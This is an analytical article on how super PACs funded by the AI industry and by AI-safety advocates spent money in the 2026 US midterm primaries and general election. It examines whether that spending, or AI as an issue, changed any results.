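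The nonprofit ran an issue ad praising Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, whose primary was on 2 June, but Transformer's tracker shows no super PAC spending on his race. The rival network, Leading the Future, also endorsed him. In April, Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against the political power of large technology companies, asked Gottheimer and four other Democrats to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement. It told them that the network was "undermining Democrats" and wanted to ban state laws protecting children and workers. Gottheimer evidently won his primary, because CNBC found that Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois was the only one of the 28 candidates supported by Leading the Future who had lost a primary by July.

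The network's super PACs stayed out of Scott Wiener's race in California's 11th District, which also voted on 2 June. Manny Rutinel won the Democratic primary in Colorado's 8th District without their help, according to Third Act, a progressive group that endorsed him. They ran their ads against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, after the primary.

The Republican primary in Utah's 3rd District was a clearer test of whether voters would punish a candidate for accepting this kind of help. Defending Our Values PAC spent nearly $880,000 on Celeste Maloy in one week at the start of June, three weeks before the vote. Her opponent, Phil Lyman, made the money central to his campaign. According to Deseret News (2026), he said nobody needed to coordinate with someone "to know they're buying your steak dinner". Maloy replied that her campaign could not coordinate with outside groups and was focusing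 on her conservative record.

Maloy won on 23 June with 67,135 votes (65.7 percent) to Lyman's 35,034 (34.3 percent), according to the State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026). Lyman carried only San Juan County, where he was once a commissioner.

The same day, Ben McAdams won the Democratic primary in Utah's 1st District. Leading the Future's Democratic arm had reserved $450,000 of television time for him, and one of his opponents, Nate Blouin, had accused billionaires of trying to buy the seat. Attacks on AI money therefore failed in Utah against candidates of both parties and both networks, but nearly succeeded in North Carolina. The AI issue alone does not explain how close Allam came to winning there, because she had other advantages, including an earlier campaign against Foushee and support from prominent progressives.

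### The remaining Republican races

Defending Our Values PAC also supported Congressman Kevin Hern for the Senate in Oklahoma, state legislator Rhett Marques in Alabama's 2nd District, and John Cowan. It backed Scott Singer, the former mayor of Boca Raton, in the August primary in Florida's 25th District.

The committee spent an unusually large amount on negative advertising in the Florida race, almost as much against Daniel Franzese, Singer's opponent, as on promoting Singer. The total of about $1.6 million makes this the network's third most expensive House primary, just behind Foushee's.

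The nonprofit's July project for Republicans began with more than $7 million in ads, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Only one of the four politicians featured, Senator Ashley Moody of Florida, still had a congressional primary ahead of her.

### What the advertisements talked about

Most ads from both AI networks did not mention AI. One example is the ad that quoted Trump's praise of Maloy. Another, described in Wieder's article, republished by News Times (2026), praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for "standing up to big pharma". The Public First network did not report spending on Hoyle, so that ad presumably came from Leading the Future, as did the immigration ads against Bores.

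Ads for Republicans in Texas also barely mentioned AI. Leading the Future's Republican arm ran an ad calling Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior", and its closest reference to AI was a mention of technology investment to "defeat China". In another, Jessica Steinmann promised to "promote and advance American innovation". Voters could read about AI on Steinmann's and De La Cruz's websites, but viewers had no reason to look there when the ads came from groups with names like Defending Our Values PAC.

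The Texas Tribune connected this silence to polls in which most voters were sceptical of AI and did not want data centres in their communities. Rick Claypool of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen made a similar point in October, saying AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout" (quoted in Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

That is a good explanation for Leading the Future, whose position on regulation was unpopular. It works less well for Public First Action, which believed that 80 percent of voters agreed with it and could have said so in every ad. Stewart told Deseret News that "the whole purpose" of the effort was to advocate for federal guidance on AI, but an ad that only repeats Trump's praise of Maloy doesn't do this. The most likely reason is that a large majority can favour guardrails on AI and still choose a congressional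 candidate based on immigration, prices or loyalty to Trump, and an advertiser who wants to win a Republican primary will talk about whatever decides it.

The group addressed AI in at least one ad, its first for Marsha Blackburn, which praised her AI bill. Others may have mentioned AI too, but nobody has published a full count of the network's ads by topic.

Winning on other subjects does not give a candidate a mandate on AI. Neither Maloy, when she speaks to her colleagues, nor the network can fairly say that Utah Republicans voted for safeguards, because the ad relied on Trump's opinion of her.

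Public First Action may not need a mandate, though. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the AI groups' strategy was to "elect kindred spirits", people who already agreed with them and would vote that way in Congress. If so, the ads only have to get those people elected. This strategy depends on choosing the right candidates, and it fits Allred much better than Mealer. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice said that politicians notice who spends money and may be afraid of angering an industry that could spend it again. This cruder kind of influence could work even on members who have no strong views about AI, and on those who never received any help, but it doesn't depend on what voters want.

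### The record in primaries

CNBC did not name the 11 races in its July count, but the super PACs' filings and the dates of the primaries identify nine of them.

| Candidate | Party | Seat | Decided on | Position at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valerie Foushee | Democrat | North Carolina, 4th District | 3 March | Incumbent | Won |
| Brian Poindexter | Democrat | Ohio, 7th District | 5 May | Not in Congress | Won |
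| Pete Ricketts | Republican | Nebraska, Senate | 12 May | Incumbent | Won |
| Bob Brooks | Democrat | Pennsylvania, 7th District | 19 May | Not in Congress | Won |
| Colin Allred | Democrat | Texas, 33rd District | 26 May (runoff) | Former congressman | Won |
| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican | Texas, 35th District | 26 May (runoff) | Not in Congress | Won, 57.6% to 42.4% |
| Alex Mealer | Republican | Texas, 9th District | 26 May (runoff) | Not in Congress | Won |
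| Celeste Maloy | Republican | Utah, 3rd District | 23 June | Incumbent | Won, 65.7% to 34.3% |
| Alex Bores | Democrat | New York, 12th District | 23 June | Not in Congress | Lost, 35% to 39% |

Jobs and Democracy PAC supported only five Democrats all year, and all five are in the table. If CNBC counted only candidates with super PAC spending, the other two winners must therefore be Republicans, from among Hern, Marques and Cowan. On that reading, the network's Republicans had won all six of their primaries by early July, and its Democrats had won four of five. The count excludes Singer because it ended before Florida voted.

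Public First Action's record of ten wins in 11 races is less impressive when compared with that of Leading the Future, which had backed 28 candidates by the same date and won with 25 of the 26 who had faced primary voters. Two networks with opposing aims can both win this often only if they mostly avoid each other and choose strong candidates, and these two fought directly in only one primary. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress thought in June that it was "still pretty early" to judge either strategy, though Fortune concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their money across 35 elections.

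Eight of the nine candidates in the table won their primaries. Three of the winners were incumbents, and five came from outside Congress. Bores, who also came from outside Congress, was the only one to lose. About 70 percent of the super PACs' support for the nine went to him. The five winners from outside Congress received about $3.6 million in total, less than a quarter of what the network spent on Bores.

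## Results in the November general election

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. By 12 November they had flipped 44 House seats and eight Senate seats, while Republicans had flipped three House seats, according to Roll Call's *Key midterm election results* (2026). The Democratic gains went well beyond the usual swing districts and included Senate seats in Kansas, Texas, South Carolina and Mississippi. Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that it was, by some measures, the party's best result since Watergate.

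The Public First network had backed candidates of both parties, and its Democrats did far better than its Republicans. Of its eight candidates in seats that were not safe for their party, all three Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost.

### The results by candidate

The table draws on Gage's guide, Sataua's article of 4 November and White's race-by-race account in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). White counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning towards one party. The vote shares are Sataua's and date from the morning after the election, so the certified figures may differ slightly.

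| Candidate | Party | Seat | Type of seat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pete Ricketts | Republican | Nebraska, Senate | Competitive | Beat Dan Osborn (independent), 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Manny Rutinel | Democrat | Colorado, 8th District | Competitive | Beat Gabe Evans (Republican incumbent) |
| Brian Poindexter | Democrat | Ohio, 7th District | Republican-held | Won |
| Bob Brooks | Democrat | Pennsylvania, 7th District | Republican-held | Won |
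| Scott Wiener | Democrat | California, 11th District | Safe for Democrats | Won |
| Josh Gottheimer | Democrat | New Jersey, 5th District | Safe for Democrats | Beat Sean Kirrane (Republican) |
| Rhett Marques | Republican | Alabama, 2nd District | Competitive | Lost to Shomari Figures (Democratic incumbent) |
| Scott Singer | Republican | Florida, 25th District | Sources differ | Lost to Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), 46.4% to 51.5% |
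| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican | Texas, 35th District | New map favoured Republicans | Lost |
| Alex Mealer | Republican | Texas, 9th District | New map favoured Republicans | Lost |

Gottheimer's place in the table is debatable, because the network's super PACs spent nothing on him and the nonprofit only praised him in an issue ad.

Gage calls Ricketts the exception among the network's losing Republicans, but leaves out Celeste Maloy, Kevin Hern and John Cowan, three other Republicans whom Defending Our Values PAC supported, as well as two Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Colin Allred. Foushee and Allred ran in Democratic strongholds, Maloy in Utah and Hern in Oklahoma, so those four had much easier races than most candidates in the table.

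Favourites usually won. White sorted the cryptocurrency industry's spending by outcome and found that the favourites the industry had helped through primaries in safe or likely seats won 43 races in November and lost four.

### Bloomberg's count of 10 winners in 17

Bloomberg's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published on 7 November, counted 10 winners among 17 backed candidates. Counting the candidates by name gives a close but different result.

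The super PACs' filings show spending in support of 13 candidates, including Alex Bores, who lost his primary in June. Adding Rutinel, whom the network helped by attacking Evans, and Wiener, whom Gage lists among the network's winners, brings the total to 15. Bores, De La Cruz, Marques, Mealer and Singer lost, while Ricketts, Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks and Wiener won. If Foushee, Allred, Maloy, Hern and Cowan also won, there were ten winners, the same number Bloomberg gives, but out of 15 candidates.

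Gottheimer and Marsha Blackburn, the new governor of Tennessee, are the obvious candidates to add to reach 17, but both won, which would make the count 12 of 17. With or without them, Bloomberg counts two more losses than there are among the named candidates.

Bloomberg probably included Bores, because leaving out primary losers would widen the gap to three. Late results could explain the gap, since a candidate whose race was still undecided on 7 November would be among the 17 but not yet among the ten. But no Public First candidate was running in any of the four competitive races that White listed as too close to call on 4 November. It is also possible that Hern or Cowan lost a primary after early July, when CNBC counted the group's primary results. That count could have included only two of Hern, Cowan and Marques.

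The group may also have told Bloomberg about candidates who appear in no federal filing, such as people running for state office. It can't simply have named everyone it advertised for, because its July project for Republicans featured three more politicians on the November ballot, Tom Cotton, Ashley Moody and Byron Donalds, who would bring the list to 20.

Whichever total is right, the super PACs' record looks better by number of candidates than by dollars spent. They spent at least $20.1 million of their $26.4 million, or 76 percent, on seats their candidate did not ultimately win. Most of that went toward Bores's race. Without it, the share is about 45 percent.

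### The split between Democrats and Republicans

Defending Our Values PAC spent $4.2 million supporting the four Republicans who lost in November and another $838,000 attacking the primary opponents of two of them, according to Transformer's totals. That was 64 percent of its spending on candidates. Jobs and Democracy PAC, its Democratic counterpart, spent $1.4 million supporting Poindexter and Brooks and opposing Evans, and Democrats took all three seats from Republicans.

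In the spring, the four Republicans had looked like reasonable choices for a group that wanted allies in the next Congress. Texas had redrawn the 9th and 35th Districts in 2025 to favour Republicans, so whoever won the Republican primary could expect to win the seat in an ordinary year. Alabama's 2nd District had also changed to favour Republicans. The network put most of its money into the primaries, which seemed likely to decide the seats, and its candidates won them.

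Cryptocurrency groups had helped elect Shomari Figures, the Democratic incumbent, in 2024, but this time they joined the network in supporting Marques and spent more than $200,000 on opposing Figures and backing Marques. White lists the race among the industry's losses, along with the Senate races in Ohio, South Carolina, Texas and four other states.

Colorado's 8th District was the network's clearest success in November. The network spent almost $600,000 against Evans after the primaries, when voters were choosing between him and Rutinel, whereas most of its other ads had run months before the general election. Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, had also spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the primary.

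Gage concludes that the bet on Republicans who distrust large technology companies "did not pay off this year". That is a fair description of the seats won, but Democrats, who went from 47 Senate seats to 55, would still need five Republicans to pass an AI law over a filibuster. Ricketts could be one of the five for a bill on chip exports.

### Pete Ricketts and Dan Osborn in Nebraska

Ricketts, a former governor, was defending a Senate seat in a strongly Republican state. Osborn, an industrial mechanic and former union leader, had run as an independent against Nebraska's other senator, Deb Fischer, in 2024 and lost by just under seven points.

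Public First's Defending Our Values PAC paid $250,765 for advertising on 10 February, and the ads began two days later, three months before the Republican primary. The group said they would promote Ricketts's support for keeping advanced AI chips away from China. This message carried some risk in a Republican primary after President Trump's H200 decision, but an ad can present export controls as toughness on China without mentioning that the president disagrees. Ricketts won the primary on 12 May.

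Transformer and OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, both put this spending at $262,625, while Sataua reports $274,485 from Fortune's own analysis of the filings. The $11,860 difference is exactly what the committee spent beyond its February payment, so Fortune very probably counted that amount twice.

According to White, all of the network's money was spent on the primary, as was $350,000 from Fellowship, a cryptocurrency super PAC. In the general election, the Fairshake network spent $13.5 million against Osborn, about 51 times what Public First had spent on Ricketts all year. Fairshake wanted to keep Ricketts on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles cryptocurrency bills, even though Osborn had also spoken well of the industry.

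Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), a study of Democratic advertising, includes an ad that attacked Ricketts for supporting tax giveaways to Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Nebraskans also saw a supportive ad that presented him as a senator who would restrict what chip companies could sell. The two claims are compatible, since a senator can favour both export controls and corporate tax breaks.

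Ricketts won by 6.6 points, almost the same margin as Fischer's over Osborn two years earlier. Other candidates took about 6 percent of the vote, and Osborn would have narrowly lost even if all their voters had chosen him. White nevertheless called the contest "unexpectedly challenging" for a Republican incumbent. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network, won only this one of its four competitive general-election races.

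For Public First Action this was a cheap success, and its only Republican win in a competitive seat.

### Scott Singer and Jared Moskowitz in Florida

In Florida's 25th District, the two AI networks supported opposing candidates. Public First, which favors stricter rules for AI companies, supported the Republican, Scott Singer, through its Republican committee. Leading the Future supported Jared Moskowitz, a sitting Democratic congressman, through its Democratic arm, Think Big.

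Moskowitz beat Singer by 51.5 percent to 46.4 percent. Think Big had spent $259,574 on Moskowitz according to Fortune's analysis, or $310,000 according to CNBC. Defending Our Values PAC spent $1.6 million, about six times Fortune's figure for Think Big, but the two sums are not directly comparable. Almost half of the $1.6 million went on attacking Singer's primary opponent, which helped Singer win the nomination but did not weaken Moskowitz.

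The other race in which the two networks directly opposed each other was the Manhattan primary between Bores and Micah Lasher. The Public First network outspent its rival in both races, but its preferred candidates lost.

It is unclear how good Singer's chances were. Sataua listed the district among the most competitive races involving AI money, but it is not among the 16 competitive races in White's results. Singer's five-point loss in such a strong year for Democrats suggests that Singer might have won in a better year for Republicans.

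### Leading the Future's results

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to Stan. Three of its candidates lost competitive races, and Gage writes that the network lost every competitive general-election race it entered. Sataua also counts the Florida race, which the network's candidate won, as competitive, which would make the record one win in four.

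| Candidate | Party | Seat | The network's support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham | Republican | South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Aaron Flint | Republican | Montana, 1st District | $590,428 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Laurie Buckhout | Republican | North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Jared Moskowitz | Democrat | Florida, 25th District | $259,574 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |

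About 96 percent of the money in these four races went to candidates who lost. Some of it was spent in primaries, as was some of Public First's money. White writes that Leading the Future supported Buckhout in her primary, and that AI groups helped Graham in both her primary runoff and the general election.

A few days before the election, Graham had received more than three times as much money from pro-AI groups as any other candidate, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Tech Oversight found an ad attacking Buckhout for her support from pro-AI groups. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 opposing Buckhout in the general election, more than Leading the Future had spent to help her.

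Leading the Future did much better in safe seats. It backed Gottheimer, whom Public First Action had also praised, in a district that forecasters rated solidly Democratic. Ritchie Torres's seat, New York's 15th District, was also solidly Democratic. Rouhandeh found that Torres was the only Democrat to have received more than $1 million from pro-AI groups. According to White's *Election results*, AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent $2.8 million on Torres, nearly all of it in the primary. Torres won easily enough in November that the race was among the first to be called.

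Wins like these can make a network's overall record look much better than its results in close races. Fairshake announced that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's money went to losing candidates.

The Public First network did better than Leading the Future in seats that were not safe for their candidates. It won four of eight, while Leading the Future won one of four, or none of three on Gage's reading. Brad Carson said, "We showed our might." Stan reported that a spokesperson for the network called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", which, given these results, was not plainly wrong about Leading the Future.

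Party predicted who won much better than either network's position on AI did. In the two networks' contested seats, counting Florida once for each network, the Democrats they backed won four times out of four and the Republicans once out of eight. Leading the Future's only winner in these seats was its only Democrat. The group had just over $20 million left after the election, and said that it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would show who actually cared.

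## Whether the backing changed any result

Nothing on the public record shows that the Public First network's support changed who won any race. If it did, the most likely case is Valerie Foushee's narrow primary win in North Carolina.

### Why a win rate is weak evidence

A group that supports only sure winners will have a perfect record even if its money has no effect. Measuring its influence means comparing each result with what would have happened without the money, which nobody can observe. Forecasters' race ratings are a reasonable substitute because they reflect the polls, the candidates and how the district usually votes. In Iowa's 3rd District, for example, Citation Needed's tracker listed Republican Zach Nunn's seat as leaning Democratic. AI companies and executives gave his campaign $146,751, but he lost, consistent with the rating.

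We can make the same comparison, roughly, for the Public First network. Leaving out John Cowan, whose seat the trackers don't list, 13 of its candidates were on the November ballot. Five of them (Foushee, Colin Allred, Scott Wiener, Celeste Maloy and Kevin Hern) ran in seats that were safe for their party or close to it. Counting those five as certain wins and the other eight as coin tosses, we would expect nine wins. If all five did win, the actual total was also nine, because Pete Ricketts, Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter and Bob Brooks won too.

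Treating each of these races as a coin toss is cruder than using forecasters' ratings, which would have given better odds to the two Texans, whose districts the state had redrawn to favour Republicans, and worse odds to Poindexter, a Democrat in a Republican-held seat. But giving the Texans a 75 percent chance each and Poindexter 25 percent only raises the prediction to 9.25 wins. A somewhat better record would not have proved much either, since luck alone produces six or more wins in eight evenly matched races about one time in seven.

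A national swing makes win rates even harder to interpret, because it moves every race in the same direction. Hashim wrote that the Democrats' gains were larger than almost anyone had predicted. In the eight less safe seats, someone who knew nothing about AI and always picked against the Republican would have been right seven times, compared with four for someone who always picked the network's candidate. The one wrong pick against a Republican would have been in the race won by Ricketts, whose main opponent was an independent.

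In Pennsylvania, the network's super PACs supported Brooks, who took the 7th District from Ryan Mackenzie. Three other Pennsylvania Republicans, Rob Bresnahan, Brian Fitzpatrick and Scott Perry, also lost their House seats, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). The super PACs had spent nothing on those three races.

Far larger sums did not protect candidates from the swing. White found that in the first twelve competitive races with a result, crypto and AI super PACs had together spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

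### What research on campaign advertising has found

Political scientists have mostly found small effects, especially in general elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, most of them on mail, phone calls and canvassing. Their best estimate of the effect on which candidate people vote for in general elections was zero. They did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party labels to go by.

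The evidence on television is similar for presidential candidates. For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed 49 ads from the 2016 campaign to about 34,000 people. On average, an ad moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. But voters know much less about most candidates for Congress. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), by John Sides, Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, compared elections from 2000 to 2018 and found that ads had much larger effects in races below the presidency.

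The effect of ads can also fade quickly. In early 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let four political scientists choose at random when and where to run its first television ads. Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) reported in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* that a heavy week of advertising raised Perry's support by about five points, but most of that gain was gone a week later.

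Few studies isolate the effect of spending by outside groups. The Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010 ended state bans on independent election spending by companies and unions. *The Business of American Democracy* (2016), by Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams, estimates that this raised Republicans' chances of winning a state house seat by about four percentage points. That is a meaningful effect, but it came from all the newly legal spending combined, not from a single group.

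Outside groups reported spending $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). The Public First network's $26.4 million was about 0.7 percent of that, but the network spent mostly in primaries, where this research suggests the money had the best chance of working. Sledge found that by late October, AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

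### The races the money could have changed

Foushee's primary met most of the conditions under which advertising works, since she faced another Democrat and the network spent heavily just before a close vote. But her opponent Nida Allam's attacks on the spending may have lost Foushee votes, and Foushee had already beaten Allam once without the network's help. The ads may have saved her seat, but she might well have won without them.

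The backing is less likely to have changed the results of the Texas and Utah primaries. In Texas, Carlos De La Cruz won his runoff by 15 points, so the ads would have had to change the minds of about one voter in thirteen. He also had President Trump's endorsement. In Utah, Maloy won by 31 points. Even if the network did decide some of its Republican primaries in Texas, Alabama and Florida, it only changed which Republican lost in November.

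In Nebraska, the network bought nearly all of its advertising for Ricketts in February. If the effect of those ads faded as quickly as that of Perry's ads, it was gone by the May primary, months before the November election.

Colorado's 8th District is the strongest case in the general election, because the network's ads against Gabe Evans ran after the primaries, but Democrats flipped many other House seats without help from an AI group.

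### How much AI mattered to voters

In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Polls that made voters choose between issues gave much less support to the idea of an "AI election". The table compares the exit poll with four others: NBC's October poll, discussed in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026); a New York Times and Siena poll, cited in Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Was this the AI election?* (2026); a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, reported in Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026); and Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026).

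| Poll | What it asked | Answers for AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | How much of a factor the issue was in the vote for Congress | 56% crucial or major |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue in deciding the vote (free choice) | Under 0.5% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove the vote | 1%, the lowest of any option |
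| Echelon Insights, June | First and second most important issues, from a list | 1% first, 4% first or second |

These results are compatible because voters in the exit poll could call several issues major factors, while the other polls asked them to name the most important one. Even in the exit poll, more voters cited government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than cited AI, as *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. This is probably the same finding and not independent confirmation, because the television networks have long shared an exit poll.

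In a larger survey, Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked 3,000 midterm voters to pick the five issues that mattered most to their vote. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports that 60 percent picked inflation and the cost of living, 39 percent jobs and the economy, 34 percent healthcare, 33 percent Social Security and Medicare, 33 percent corruption, and 30 percent immigration. When voters described the message they wanted to send, 27 percent called for change and 24 percent said something against Trump.

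Some commentators replied that AI was part of these larger issues. Reason argued that voters' main worry about data centres was their electricity bills, so anger about data centres added to their anger about prices. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) similarly linked AI to the economy, corruption and the feeling that government serves the wealthy. This is plausible but hard to test, because if any complaint about prices might have been about data centres, almost any result could count as evidence that AI mattered.

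Reason also reported that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggested that Republicans had turned against data centres too, leaving Democrats little to gain from the subject. Alternatively, Democrats in harder districts may have been more likely to try the message. Either way, the pattern doesn't support the claim that campaigning on AI won seats.

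### Why opposition to data centres is different

The clearest votes on an AI issue were local. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers, according to Mills. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other projects. Reason counted two exceptions the day after the election, but later counts agree on one.

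A town usually votes on data centres only after someone proposes to build one, so these places were not typical. The total also includes some loosely related measures, such as a ban on certain battery storage systems in Emporia, Kansas. But national surveys found the same opposition. An August survey of 1,000 adults by University of Massachusetts researchers found that 65 percent opposed data centres in their own communities, including 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

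The reasons people gave for opposing data centres had little to do with the rules Public First Action wanted. In their own words, 28 percent mentioned damage to the environment, such as the use of scarce water, and 15 percent mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life. A company could meet these objections by building somewhere else, using less water or paying more for its electricity, and still be free to release a dangerous model without testing it. A law that required testing would not reduce a data centre's noise or water use.

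The network backed Foushee, who was less restrictive on data centres than the opponent she beat, and its Defending Our Values PAC took no position on them. A vote for a moratorium on data centre construction in Ohio was therefore not a vote for the network's programme.

Concern about data centres overlaps to some extent with concern about AI. Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless" and wonder whether they would expand surveillance, and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School thought wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw them. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. That is closer to support for regulation, though a "crackdown" could mean ending tax breaks as easily as testing models.

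Opposition to data centres did not decide most people's votes either. CBS News found that most voters who opposed a local data centre supported Democrats, but most Republicans opposed one too and still voted Republican. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a poll published by the climate group Climate Power, in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters. But voters can trust a party more on an issue without choosing it for that reason, and Climate Power has an interest in the result.

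Newsweek made the stronger claim that the lawmakers keenest on AI were the most likely to lose. It had rated every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans it listed as defeated were "boosters". That number means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. On data centres, the subject with the largest gap, party predicted a member's position, so in a Democratic landslide the losers were bound to be mostly boosters. Newsweek also wrote that two of the five defeated Republican senators were boosters, "or 60 percent". Two of five is 40 percent, and Newsweek reached 60 only by adding Darline Graham, who had received AI money.

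### Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together

Two other super PACs, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, wanted tougher rules for AI. According to Gage, all six candidates that Tomorrow Together opposed in the general election lost, as did all five that Guardrails Alliance opposed. Both opposed Jon Husted, the Ohio senator, so they opposed ten candidates in total.

Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance were both closer to the Democratic Party than the Public First network was. Tomorrow Together's leaders include Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Guardrails Alliance has support from teachers' unions and AI workers. Curi (2026) reported in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that both groups also talked about AI in their ads, while the two larger networks largely avoided the subject.

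This makes the two groups' results a better test of AI as a campaign issue, but still a poor one. Nine of the ten people they targeted were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate. The groups also chose their targets late. Guardrails Alliance announced its first general-election ads, with a budget of $1.2 million, on 7 October (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). By then it was much easier to tell which candidates were in trouble than in February, when Public First was choosing allies.

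Party affiliation cannot explain why the tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, lost. Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist, defeated him after Guardrails Alliance attacked him as a candidate with AI industry support. Gomez was already vulnerable to a challenge from the left, having beaten another progressive by less than three points in 2022. Still, his defeat is better evidence that the group's strategy works than its four wins over Republicans are.

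Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, is another possible example. Guardrails Alliance supported him, and he called AI the election's most important issue and linked it to jobs and prices. His victory at least shows that a candidate could campaign openly on AI and win a large state, though he too was a Democrat in a very good year for Democrats.

### How the two sides and outside groups interpreted the result

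Public First's spokesperson called the election "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. The industry's position did get worse. Hashim thought strong AI legislation was now much more likely, but he attributed this to the Democratic victory, which the network did not cause.

Leading the Future answered that it was planning for 2028. Nobody can test that yet, but the network will need new money. Greg Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation in the autumn after pressure from technology workers, Curi reported. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Before the election, the industry's supporters said that safety groups would try to take credit for wins they hadn't caused. The results in the network's races are consistent with that complaint.

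The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from advanced AI, was more careful than either network. In its newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote that it was unclear how strongly AI had affected the congressional results, a view that fits the surveys well. But they also called Tomorrow Together's six wins a "striking" example of success for supporters of AI regulation, and all six were over Republicans.

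*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, separates AI's role in the campaign, its influence on voters and ballot measures, and the effect of the results on policy. This division is useful because the winners will write the laws, and they can transform AI policy even if few people voted because of AI.

Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) that Republicans had lost ground on AI safety and could win the issue by 2028 if they wrote Trump's AI accord into law. The evidence that they lost ground on safety specifically is thin. In Newsweek's ratings, the average Republican and Democrat in Congress were close together on safety and regulation and far apart only on data centres, which is also where polls showed a Democratic advantage.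 But even if Spicer is wrong about the voters, some Republicans may support the kind of law that Public First Action wants if enough of them believe they lost votes over AI safety.

### Whether the money influences lawmakers anyway

Both AI networks also hoped to frighten or reassure politicians outside the races they spent money on, and that effect does not depend on who wins.

Alex Bores's defeat does not seem to have frightened many people away from AI safety. Axios concluded the day after the primary that it was no sign of future candidates backing away from the issue, since the winner had co-sponsored Bores's bill. But fear is hard to detect, because campaign finance trackers don't record legislators who quietly drop a bill or never write one.

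It is just as hard to prove that groups like Public First encouraged politicians to confront AI companies. A few days before the election, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Democrats would summon AI chief executives before Congress if they won the House, according to Hashim and colleagues. He may have felt safer saying this because such groups existed, or he may have been responding to polls.

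Politicians were responding to voters. The Democratic adviser Andrew Mamo said at a Newsweek event that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. In the Senate, Husted sponsored a bill to protect households from paying for the power grid upgrades that data centres need. Abbott and Husted still lost. Their changes of position are easier to attribute to public opinion than to any super PAC.

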